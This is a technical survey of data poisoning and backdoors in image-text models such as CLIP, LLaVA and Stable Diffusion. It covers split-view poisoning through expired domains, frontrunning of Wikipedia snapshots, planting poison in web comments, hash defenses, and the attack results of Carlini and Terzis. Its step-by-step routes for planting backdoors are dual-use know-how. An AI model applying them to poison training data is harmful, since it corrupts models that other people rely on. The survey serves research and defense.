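# Backdoors and Data Poisoning in Vision-Language and Text-to-Image Models

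## Image-text models, data poisoning and backdoors

Image-text models are neural networks trained on images paired with text. Some classify photographs, some answer questions about an image, and some generate an image on request. They need millions or billions of image-text pairs, and developers collect most of these from the open web, where nobody checks each one. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, a behavior that the model learns in training but shows only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photo.

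NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, extended the attack to image-text models. They poisoned 300 pairs in a dataset of 3 million (0.01%), and the resulting backdoor worked about half the time.

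Different kinds of model learn different things from the same image-caption pair. For example, a photo of a dog on a beach might have the caption "a dog running on the sand". A contrastive model learns to match the photo with this caption and not with other captions in the data. An assistant learns to produce the caption when given the photo and a request to describe it. A text-to-image generator learns to produce an image like the photo when given the caption. All of their training objectives treat the pair as correct, so the models learn from a false caption in the same way as from a true one.

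### Contrastive models and the CLIP loss

CLIP, the best-known family of contrastively trained models, comes from OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. Contrastive pretraining adjusts both encoders until matching pairs get similar embeddings and other pairs do not. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows,

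$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their lengths make no difference.

Training goes through the data in batches. For a batch of N pairs the model computes all N² similarities between an image and a caption, of which N belong to true pairs. Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024, so each step set 1,024 matching combinations against 1,047,552 mismatched ones. Write $s_{jk}$ for the similarity of image j and caption k. The loss that Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, give for CLIP is then

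$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}\;-\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}.$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image j, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it gives to the right image for caption k, out of all the images in the batch. The loss falls as both probabilities rise.

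The temperature τ is learned during training along with the model's other parameters. Lowering it makes the same difference in similarity produce a larger difference in probability. Suppose the right caption has similarity 0.3 with an image and its only rival has 0.2. The right caption gets a probability of about 52% at τ = 1 and more than 99.99% at τ = 0.01.

The formula also partly explains why a few bad pairs can matter. If $p_j$ is the probability the model assigns to the caption paired with image j, training pulls the two together with a strength proportional to $(1-p_j)/\tau$. A pair that the model already matches has $p_j$ near 1 and barely changes the weights. For a photo of a dog with a caption about basketball, $p_j$ starts near 0, so the pair gets almost the full pull on every pass through the data (Carlini and Terzis made 30 passes) until the model has learned it.

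After training, CLIP can classify images into categories that nobody specified beforehand, which is what "zero-shot" means. The user writes a sentence for each label, such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat", and the text encoder embeds the sentences. The image encoder embeds the picture, and the answer is the label whose sentence lies closest:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_i\;\cos\big(f(x),\,g(t_i)\big),$$

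where f is the image encoder, g the text encoder, x the picture and $t_i$ the sentence for label i. An attacker who can move the embedding of one picture toward sentences about basketball has therefore changed its classification without touching any classifier. People also use the image encoder by itself, as a source of features for some other system, and a poisoned embedding goes along with it.

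### Assistants and image generators

A vision-language assistant joins an image encoder to a language model and answers in text about images. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open example whose successor, LLaVA-1.5, is still used in poisoning experiments. CLIP's image encoder first turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors. A projector then converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA the projector is a single matrix W, so H = WZ, where Z is the features and H is the resulting "visual tokens". The language model takes these tokens together with the user's question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

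The assistant learns to do this through visual instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on triples of image, instruction and response. For an image I, an instruction x and a response y of T tokens, training minimizes

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,I).$$

The loss is computed only on the response, conditioned on the picture and the instruction. A poisoned triple therefore trains the model to associate some feature of the picture or the instruction with a response the attacker chose.

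Developers often freeze part of the model during this process, so that training doesn't change its weights. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then the projector and the language model together, on 158,000 instruction examples. They kept the image encoder frozen throughout. Freezing the encoder is still common during instruction tuning, but the encoder of a current model may have been trained at other stages. Alibaba trained all parts of its open assistant Qwen2.5-VL together at an earlier stage, then froze the encoder for fine-tuning, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). For its successor, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that trains only the projector and a second that trains the whole model on about a trillion tokens.

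A frozen encoder cannot pick up poison from the instruction data, but it keeps whatever it learned before, usually in contrastive pretraining. Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP 2, a later relative of CLIP trained on 40 billion image-text examples. SigLIP 2 encoders also took the top nine places in the comparison in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). A few newer assistants, including NEO and Mono-InternVL, have no separate image encoder, as *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) notes, but they are still the exception.

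Text-to-image diffusion models learn to remove noise. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that Stable Diffusion follows. An encoder compresses a training picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the training code adds random noise ε to the grid, and a network predicts that noise. The network also receives c, the embedding of the caption, which Stable Diffusion computes with CLIP's text encoder. Training minimizes the average of $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2$, where $z_t$ is the noisy grid at step t and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The caption influences the picture through cross-attention, $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$. Each location in the picture supplies a query (a row of Q), each caption token supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V), and d is the length of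 a key. How well a query matches a key determines how much of the token's value is added at that location, so the word "dog" can push one region toward fur without changing the sky. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the prompt's embedding at every step, and a decoder expands the result to full size.

### Kinds of poison

Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for one chosen image or concept, with no trigger. The attacker has nothing left to do after training, because anyone who submits that image, or asks a generator for that concept, gets the attacker's result. A backdoor affects any input that contains the trigger, which may be a pattern, an object, a phrase or a meaning. Someone or something has to add the trigger to the input. A generator's image is its output, so the trigger is normally in the prompt.

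Poisoned pairs also differ in whether a person looking at them would notice anything wrong. In dirty-label poison, the text visibly mismatches the image, while in clean-label poison it appears to match. Here is one example pair for each combination, for an attacker who wants the model to classify an image as "basketball" (an example target from Carlini and Terzis).

| | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
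|---|---|---|
| **Targeted poisoning** | One particular photo of a dog, with the caption "a kid playing with a basketball" | A photo of a basketball, with faint changes that move its embedding close to that of the dog photo, and the caption "a basketball on a court" |
| **Backdoor** | A street scene with a checkerboard patch in the corner, and the caption "a kid playing with a basketball" | A basketball game with the same patch in the corner, and the caption "players at a basketball game" |

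In the targeted clean-label case, a person sees a ball, but the encoder places the picture near the dog, and training then associates that region with the word "basketball". In the backdoor case, the patch appears alongside basketballs often enough to become a cue for them. The cue is weak because the ball in the picture already accounts for the caption. This presumably explains NIST's observation that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples.

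Researchers define clean-label attacks differently. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as clean-label only if the attacker alters only images and leaves the dataset's existing text unchanged. Shadowcast, a 2024 attack on assistants, does not meet this definition because its attacker also writes new text, but it does meet a looser one that requires only that text and image appear to match.

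The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and the poison count is their number. Neither is much use alone, because a rate of 0.01% means 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million and 1,500 in one of 15 million.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. For a backdoor, a test case is normally an input with the trigger added. Targeted poisoning has only one chosen image per attack, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted how many misclassified their image. An ASR also needs a baseline, because a clean model may sometimes do what the attacker wants. *BackdoorVLM*, a 2025 benchmark of attacks on assistants, includes jailbreaks, where the attacker wants answers to harmful requests. In its tests, the clean LLaVA-1.5-7B already gave such answers 35.6% of the time with no trigger.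 Clean accuracy is the model's performance on ordinary inputs without a trigger.

### What the attacker controls

A data-level attacker can only add or change training examples, for instance by publishing a dataset or by altering web pages that dataset builders later download. Somebody else picks the model, runs the training and may filter the data first. A training-level attacker also controls how the model is trained, and typically offers the finished model for download. In *BackdoorVLM*'s notation, training on a poisoned dataset minimizes

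$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[\mathcal{L}_c]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poison}}[\mathcal{L}_b].$$

A data-level attacker is limited to $\mathcal{L}_b=\mathcal{L}_c$ and λ = 1, because the victim's code applies the same loss and weight to every example. A training-level attacker can choose another loss for the poisoned examples, or raise λ until the model learns the backdoor. Results for the stronger, training-level attacker do not automatically apply to the data-level attacker.

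Altering only the input to a finished model is a different kind of attack, which NIST calls evasion. The attacker finds a small change to a picture, often too faint to see, that makes a clean model misread it. This exploits a weakness that nobody planted. A backdoor attack, by contrast, requires control over both some of the training data and the input at test time.

A backdoor trigger can also work as an adversarial perturbation. Guo and colleagues first optimized their trigger to disrupt CLIP's matching of images and text, so it has some effect even on clean models. Testing the same trigger on a clean model shows how much of the attack's success remains without poisoning.

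### Why a poisoned model passes ordinary tests

Poisoning meant only to ruin a model is easy to notice because it lowers accuracy everywhere, including on standard metrics. Targeted poisoning and backdoors are harder to notice because they leave almost all of the model's behavior unchanged. On a benchmark of 50,000 images, one wrong answer changes accuracy by 0.002 percentage points, and the attacker's chosen image is probably not in the benchmark anyway. A backdoor can affect every image that carries the trigger patch without lowering accuracy on a test set that contains no such images. None of the models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one.

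*BackdoorVLM* fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 20,000 clean examples plus roughly 200 poisoned ones (a rate of about 1%) to make the model refuse to answer whenever a trigger appeared. The attack success rate was 0% with a small image patch, 97.3% with a picture blended faintly over the whole image, and 100% with a text trigger. The three models scored almost the same on ordinary visual questions (75.3, 75.1 and 75.2), so those scores alone could not show which model was safe to use.

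More testing of the same sort would not help, since the tester does not know the trigger and there are far too many possible images and phrases to search blindly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how an attacker who controls training can build a digital signature check into any classifier, so that the backdoor activates only on inputs with a valid signature. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can detect the backdoor by querying the model. For certain simpler learning algorithms, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can inspect the weights and the training data. The proof does not cover an attacker who can only add pairs to a dataset, whose backdoor has to emerge from someone else's ordinary training run.

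## How poisoned pairs enter web-scale datasets

A data-level attacker must get poisoned pairs into a dataset that other people build and download. Most poisoning research skips this step and assumes the dataset is already poisoned. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this step for ten popular datasets and found that an attacker with little money or skill could have poisoned all ten because of the way curators publish them.

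### Datasets made of links

Most large public image-text datasets contain links to images instead of the images themselves. LAION-5B, parts of which were used to train Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, is a table of more than five billion web addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing them would raise privacy and copyright problems. Links are easier to defend, and *Questions, answered*, a page by the non-profit LAION, which made the dataset, cites EU and German law as permitting anyone to publish such a list for research.

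The captions also come from the web. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*. LAION searched the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the web, for images with alt text, the description a page's author can attach to an image for people who cannot see it. LAION downloaded the images, used the alt text as captions, and compared each image with its caption using CLIP. It dropped about 90% of the pairs because they scored too low.

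CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs released in 2023 by the DataComp research project. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), its curators downloaded 16.8 billion images and filtered them, but released only a table of image addresses, captions and metadata. Anyone who wants to train on CommonPool has to download the images again, with a script built on the free program *img2dataset* (Beaumont, 2021). Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, though that figure counts downloads of the tables, not complete crawls of the images.

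### Split-view poisoning

The curator and later users of a dataset visit each address at different times and may receive different images. The curator visits address $u_i$, receives image $x_i$ and lists the address with caption $c_i$. Months or years later, a user visits $u_i$, receives image $x_i'$ and trains on the pair $(x_i', c_i)$. Whoever controls the server at that point chooses $x_i'$. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

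Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker could take over web addresses listed in a dataset without hacking a server. Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, somebody else can register the name and answer requests for all the old addresses. The new owner doesn't have to know who will download the dataset, or when.

This attacker controls the images but not the captions, which the curator has already published in a table. To make a model classify a photo of a dog as a basketball, the attacker has to find addresses whose captions already mention basketballs and serve the dog photo there. An attack that depends on unusual wording, such as a trigger phrase for an image generator, is possible only if that wording already appears beside images the attacker can replace. Carlini and Terzis, by contrast, had assumed an attacker who supplies both the image and the caption. Carlini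 and colleagues trained a CLIP model on an altered private copy of LAION-400M and confirmed that swapping images alone can be enough for targeted poisoning. The attacker's images can also shape the captions when developers discard the alt text and have a model describe the downloaded images, as Merchant and colleagues did for 19 million pictures.

Split-view poisoning can get past a filter that might catch a bad pair put on the web for a crawler to find. LAION's CLIP filter would probably have rejected a dog photo with a basketball caption. In a split-view attack, the filter checked the original image, which did show a basketball, and the mismatch exists only in the user's copy. To catch it, the user has to run the filter again after downloading.

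### How much of each dataset was for sale

To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues used two data centers to look up every domain in the ten datasets, once in May 2022 and once in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. Expired domains accounted for 0.29% of the images in LAION-2B-en (2.3 billion images, released in 2022), 0.71% in LAION-400M (408 million, 2021) and 6.48% in PubFig, a collection of about 60,000 celebrity photos from 2010. Older datasets were generally more exposed because their domains had had more time to lapse.

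Only some of these domains were for sale, but at July 2023 prices, control of at least 0.01% of each dataset cost less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images, far more than the 300 pairs Carlini and Terzis had poisoned for their backdoor.

New datasets are also vulnerable. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022 with 747 million pairs, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images, or roughly 750,000, for less than $1,000 that same day. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some of the earliest domains had expired before the list was released.

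This attack affects only people who still download the datasets, not those who reuse old copies. To measure how many people still do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering every one with a "not found" error so that nobody received a changed image. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the same IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's links on those domains, included links from all six, and requested little else. For CC3M, a set of 3.3 million pairs from 2018, this test reduced the count from 2,401 addresses a month to 64. In total, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned the same domains could have poisoned. The true number may be higher, because a download spread over several IP addresses would often fail the test.

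### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues also searched for past attacks. After a split-view attack through an expired domain, both the domain's owner and its images should differ from those at the dataset's release. The researchers checked for this in CC3M, for which they had the original images. Among the domains with more than ten images, one fit the pattern, and it belonged to a domain trader whose server returned an advertisement for every image request.

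LAION-400M was harder to check because 183 million of its images, across 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains, had changed at least slightly by August 2022. The researchers therefore inspected a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that looked malicious.

That is decent evidence against large-scale abuse of expired domains up to 2022, but it is little help in judging other routes. The search would have missed a hacked site that never changed owner and could not have found poison that was already online when the curator first visited. CPO Magazine, reporting on later government guidance, said that malicious actors have been seen using split-view poisoning, which goes further than anything Carlini and colleagues found.

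### Frontrunning a scheduled snapshot

Some datasets contain snapshots of a site's content taken at a set time, and Wikipedia is the main example of such a site. It forbids crawlers from scraping its live pages and publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which many training sets use. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. But pages are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker who edits a page just before it is copied can get the edit into the snapshot. The edit then stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer reverts the page a few minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

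"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in one snapshot. The estimate was based on 18 months of edit history, and the researchers made no edits. Estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Wikipedia would be unlikely to let anyone vandalize that many articles without blocking accounts, as the paper acknowledges, so these figures are better read as the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot. The risk is mainly to language models, although image-text datasets also list many pictures from Wikipedia articles.

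Changing the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots helps considerably. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer predict when a given article would be copied. Carlini and colleagues estimate that 89.5% of articles would then be safe from a malicious edit that lasts the average 2.5 hours. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. By their figures, editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Neither change protects rarely read pages well or stops an edit that looks fine to a human reader.

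### Comments on other people's pages

Buying domains and editing Wikipedia both exploit sources that the attacker knows a dataset will use. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who doesn't know which pages a developer will collect and instead leaves automated comments on many websites. The study covers only text for language models, but unlike Carlini and colleagues' work, it measures how much of the planted text remains after crawling and filtering.

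Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include})=P(\text{injectable})\times P(\text{captured}\mid\text{injectable})\times P(\text{not filtered}\mid\text{captured},\text{injectable}).$$

The researchers estimated the rate at each of three stages using archived pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced real comments in the archived copies with poisoned ones and ran a standard tool that extracts a page's text, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived. They then applied the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the remaining pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of those, so 5.5% passed all the filters. Multiplying the rates for the three stages gives about 0.13%, the estimated share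 of pages through which a planted comment could reach the training data.

So if someone tried to comment on random pages from the crawl, about one in 750 attempts would put text in the training data. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, as earlier work reported, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. This estimate probably somewhat overstates the attacker's chances, because it counts every page with comments as open. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 23% let people post without an account. Sites may also have bot defenses that aren't visible in an archived page.

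Graf and colleagues also found that automated advertising fails as a route for poisoned data. It lets outsiders put content on other people's pages, but the ads load only after the page does, usually inside a sealed frame. Among more than a million ad slots in the crawl, they found no text ads.

The three-stage calculation also applies to images, but the numbers do not. Many comment forms accept only text, so the share of pages where a stranger can add a picture is presumably lower. A comment would not become a caption in a dataset like LAION-5B, which takes captions only from alt text. Filtering also differs, because image-text curators compare each picture with its caption and may discard nine pairs in ten. A clean-label pair would be more likely to pass this test than a dirty-label one. Comment text is a more direct concern for datasets such as MMC4 and OBELISC, which keep images with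 the surrounding page text. The ad result is easier to apply to images. Image banners made up only 0.15% of the ad slots and appeared on 887 of 330,567 pages.

Rewriting the text also removes some planted content, but it removes unusual strings more often than claims in ordinary prose. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased 300 documents containing a planted trigger string, the trigger remained in 6.7% of them. In another 300 documents, claims that one brand was better than another remained in 65.3%. Replacing alt text with machine-written captions would likewise remove most odd trigger phrases, but it would not protect against a poisoned image.

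### Hashes, and why people leave them off

A well-known defense against split-view poisoning is to check each downloaded image against a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string, and any change to the file produces a different string. The curator hashes each image during the original download and publishes the hash next to the link. The user's software then hashes each image it receives and discards any that do not match. Nobody knows a practical way to make a poisoned image with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one.

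Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy criticized the paper because the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked these checks, and that there was a reason for it.

Hash checks reject many harmless images because websites often resize, crop or compress images, and any of these changes the hash. Researchers who still had the original CC3M images from 2018 compared them with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A user who required a match would have lost two thirds of the dataset, nearly all of it harmless. Dead links shrink datasets even without a hash check. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found that only 9.8 million of the 12.8 million links in CommonPool's smallest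 version still worked.

A perceptual hash summarizes how a picture looks rather than the exact bytes of the file, so it tolerates small changes. This keeps more of the dataset, but an attacker can exploit the same tolerance. Researchers have repeatedly built images that fool perceptual hashes, and a poisoner could do the same by adjusting the poisoned image until its hash matched that of the original. Such a hash can catch careless replacements and accidental ones, such as the advertisements on the CC3M domain, but it gives little protection against an attacker who knows it is being used.

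Many of the main datasets now come with hashes, partly because Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers:

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Hash of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | SHA-256, added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | SHA-256, added after the study |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | SHA-256, added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | Perceptual hash only |
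| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion | SHA-256 |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 million | None |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | None |
| Re-LAION-5B | 2024 | 5.5 billion | MD5, an older hash function |

*DataComp* (2023) describes the hash column in CommonPool's metadata as a "Safeguard for data poisoning". MMC4-FF and OBELISC appeared after the first version of the Carlini paper but still had no hashes when the paper was updated. Link lists are also used for newer kinds of data. LAION's *Open by default* describes LAION-BVD, a dataset built around 1.3 billion video addresses, and mentions no hashes for it.

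Published hashes protect users only if their download tools check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, another set of face photos, had hashes before the study, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. *img2dataset*, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged, gained a verification option because of their work. According to a 2024 copy of its documentation, the option is off unless the user or a dataset's own script turns it on, and some images whose hashes don't match are still good.

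### When the first copy is already poisoned

A matching hash shows only that the user has the same file as the curator. If the attacker's image was already online when the curator first visited, the curator hashed the poisoned image, and every user who checks the hash will keep it. This attacker also writes the alt text and so controls both the image and its caption, but the pair now has to pass the curator's filters.

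A hash can only reveal swaps made after it was computed. LAION (2024) computed the hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023, prompted by the Carlini study, while the underlying crawl data ended in September 2022. It argues that with these hashes, no previously unknown image can enter a training set built from the links. That holds for images swapped after March 2023, provided users check the hashes. If LAION had to download images again to hash them, an image swapped in the preceding months would now have a valid hash. The use of MD5 leaves a smaller gap, because people can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. Someone who hosted an image from the start could have prepared a harmless version and a poisoned one this way. A later buyer of the domain could not do this for an image that somebody else had made.

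The open web has no trusted first copy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could accept an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. They did not test the idea, and it would discard most pictures that appear in only one place.

Governments have taken up part of this advice. On 22 May 2025 the NSA, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, which is voluntary and not aimed mainly at the companies that train the largest models. The guidance covers both split-view and frontrunning poisoning. According to Periop Leader (2025),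 the agencies ask data users to verify the hashes of raw files, require certification for models they obtain from others, and use content credentials, which record a file's origin and edits.

The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) has the broader goal of data that is free of malicious content and has not been tampered with at any stage. Hashes can help detect tampering after the first download, but finding malicious content that was there from the beginning requires examining the pairs themselves.

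## Targeted poisoning and patch backdoors in contrastive pretraining

Much of the research on poisoning CLIP builds on two attacks that Carlini and Terzis published in 2021. In both, the attacker tampers only with the training data, adding a small number of image-caption pairs.

### One image with many captions

For targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one image x′ and a wrong label for it, say "basketball", and collects a set C of captions that fit the label. The poison is the same image paired with each caption in turn:

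$$P=\{(x',c):c\in C\}.$$

Carlini and Terzis built the caption set C in two ways. The first was to search the training data for captions containing the label. Most of these captions were suitable, but a few were not, such as one about a basketball hoop on a rural house. The second was to use the 80 sentence templates that CLIP's developers use for zero-shot classification, such as "a photo of a basketball". This assumes the attacker knows how people will later use the model.

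Someone attacking an ordinary classifier can change the label directly. CLIP has no labels, so the attacker has to move the embedding of x′ and hope that the classification changes with it. This can fail because training can lower the loss by moving the image's embedding toward the caption's, the caption's toward the image's, or both. Suppose x′ is a photo of a dog with only one poisoned caption, which describes a basketball. If mostly the caption's embedding moves, the pair's loss is low, but the photo's embedding stays near those of other dog photos. A zero-shot classifier that uses a different sentence about basketballs would then still classify the photo as a dog.

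Using many different captions makes it much more likely that the image moves. Write f(x′) for the image's embedding and $g(c_i)$ for the embedding of caption i, all scaled to length 1. The total similarity over m poisoned pairs is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x')\cdot g(c_i)=m\,f(x')\cdot\bar g,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of the caption embeddings. Turning f(x′) toward $\bar g$ improves the fit of all the pairs at once. To get the same result from the text encoder, training would have to move m different captions, and clean photos of basketballs keep pulling captions like these back. Averaging probably helps the attacker too. The captions mention different courts, players and hoops, and these details partly cancel out, so $\bar g$ mostly reflects what the captions have in common.

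A later experiment supports this account. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on 1 million pairs from CC3M, using 35 machine-written captions for each of 24 target images (0.0035% of the data per image). With fairly repetitive captions, the attack succeeded on 18 of the 24 images. With the same number of more varied captions, it succeeded on 23. The difference is not large, but it is in the expected direction.

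### Many images with one patch

For a backdoor, the attacker varies the images as well. Carlini and Terzis put the same small checkerboard patch on different training images and paired them with captions that mention the target label. The patch is the only thing these images share, so the easiest way for the model to fit the pairs is to move the embedding of any patched image toward the label, whatever else the image shows.

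*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi et al., 2023) measured this effect in ResNet-50 models trained on CC3M, using a faint pattern blended over the whole image as the trigger. In a clean model, the embeddings of an image and its copy with the trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.8. In a model trained with 1,500 poisoned pairs (0.05% of the data), the similarity fell to about 0.19, because the trigger affected the embedding more than the rest of the image did.

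A backdoor should need more poisoned examples than a targeted attack because it has to work on images the model has never seen. In targeted poisoning, the target image is in the training data, so the model only has to memorize it.

### Results on 3 million and 15 million pairs

Carlini and Terzis trained an open-source version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder on CC3M and on a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photos. For each targeted attack, they chose a random image and a random target class from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos. Each success rate comes from 32 models.

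Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in CC3M (0.0001%) gave the attack a 40% success rate. On YFCC, 15 poisoned pairs, the same proportion, succeeded 20% of the time. These success rates are rough because, with 32 models, their standard errors are 7 to 9 points. A clean model would almost never pick the attacker's label by accident, since there are 999 others. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones, required a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a thousand times higher.

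Testing backdoors took more compute than testing targeted poisoning. The researchers could poison several target images in the same model but could plant only one backdoor per model, so they trained 32 new models for each poison count. They tried three counts, from 150 to 1,500 patched images, using about 10,000 GPU-hours in total. The success rate of about 50% with 300 patched images in CC3M (0.01% of the dataset) comes from these tests.

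Carlini and Terzis also tested linear probes, in which a developer keeps only the image encoder and trains a simple classifier on its embeddings. In the targeted attacks, the probe misclassified the image exactly when the zero-shot classifier did. In the backdoor attacks, a patch sometimes fooled the zero-shot classifier but not the probe built on the same encoder. They had no explanation for this.

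### The backdoor z-score

Training 32 models for every variation of the attack would have cost too much, so for further tests Carlini and Terzis used a measure that varies less from one model to the next. Their backdoor z-score compares how similar two random images look to the encoder with the patch on both and with no patch on either:

$$z=\frac{\bar s_{\text{patched}}-\bar s_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}.$$

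Here $\bar s$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of images, and σ is the standard deviation of that similarity for clean images. (The paper's formula divides by the variance, but its text uses standard deviations, which match the reported values.) After training with 300 patched images, pairs of patched images had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of clean images, which gives a z-score of about 5.

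Carlini and Terzis found that the chance of two images getting the same label rises exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings, so they use the z-score as a proxy for the attack success rate. With this measure, eight models per setting were enough.

However, the z-score measures how close patched images are to each other, not how close they are to the attacker's label. If the patch moved every image to a point between "basketball" and "volleyball", the z-score would be high even if the classifier always predicted "volleyball" when the attacker's target was "basketball".

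### Why other researchers got nearly 100%

In 2025, Huang and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 100% at the same poisoning rate of 0.01%. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues reached 99.94%, also with a ResNet-50, by adding a patch to 1,500 images in CC3M (0.05% of the dataset). Oddly, Carlini and Terzis reached only about 50%.

In eight models of roughly the usual size, the z-score was always between 5.1 and 5.9, so the models seem to have learned the patch every time. If so, the failures probably occurred because patched images clustered near the wrong label.

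Two differences between the experiments could have caused this. The first is the captions. For their backdoors, Carlini and Terzis used only captions from the training data, some of which fit the label badly. Bansal and colleagues used template sentences such as "a photo of a banana", which are almost identical to the text a zero-shot classifier compares the image with.

The papers also differ in their choice of label. Bansal and colleagues always used "banana", while Carlini and Terzis drew their labels at random from ImageNet, which includes many obscure classes. Yao and colleagues found that more than half of ImageNet's classes have too few captions in a collection of a million pairs to supply even 30 poisoned ones. An attacker who relies on existing captions would soon run out for such a class, and the model may learn the label's meaning poorly even without poisoning.

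Bansal and colleagues also trained for longer, making 64 passes through the data in batches of 128. This amounts to about 1.5 million weight updates, compared with about 88,000 for Carlini and Terzis. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The 50% figure is best read as the result of one fairly unfavorable setup, not as what 300 patched images can achieve in general.

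A clean-label version of the attack was slightly less effective. Bansal and colleagues added the patch to 1,500 images whose captions already mentioned bananas and left the captions unchanged. The attack succeeded 83.58% of the time.

### Patch size, patch placement and model size

Carlini and Terzis used the z-score to find out which features of the attack matter, in tests on all or part of CC3M.

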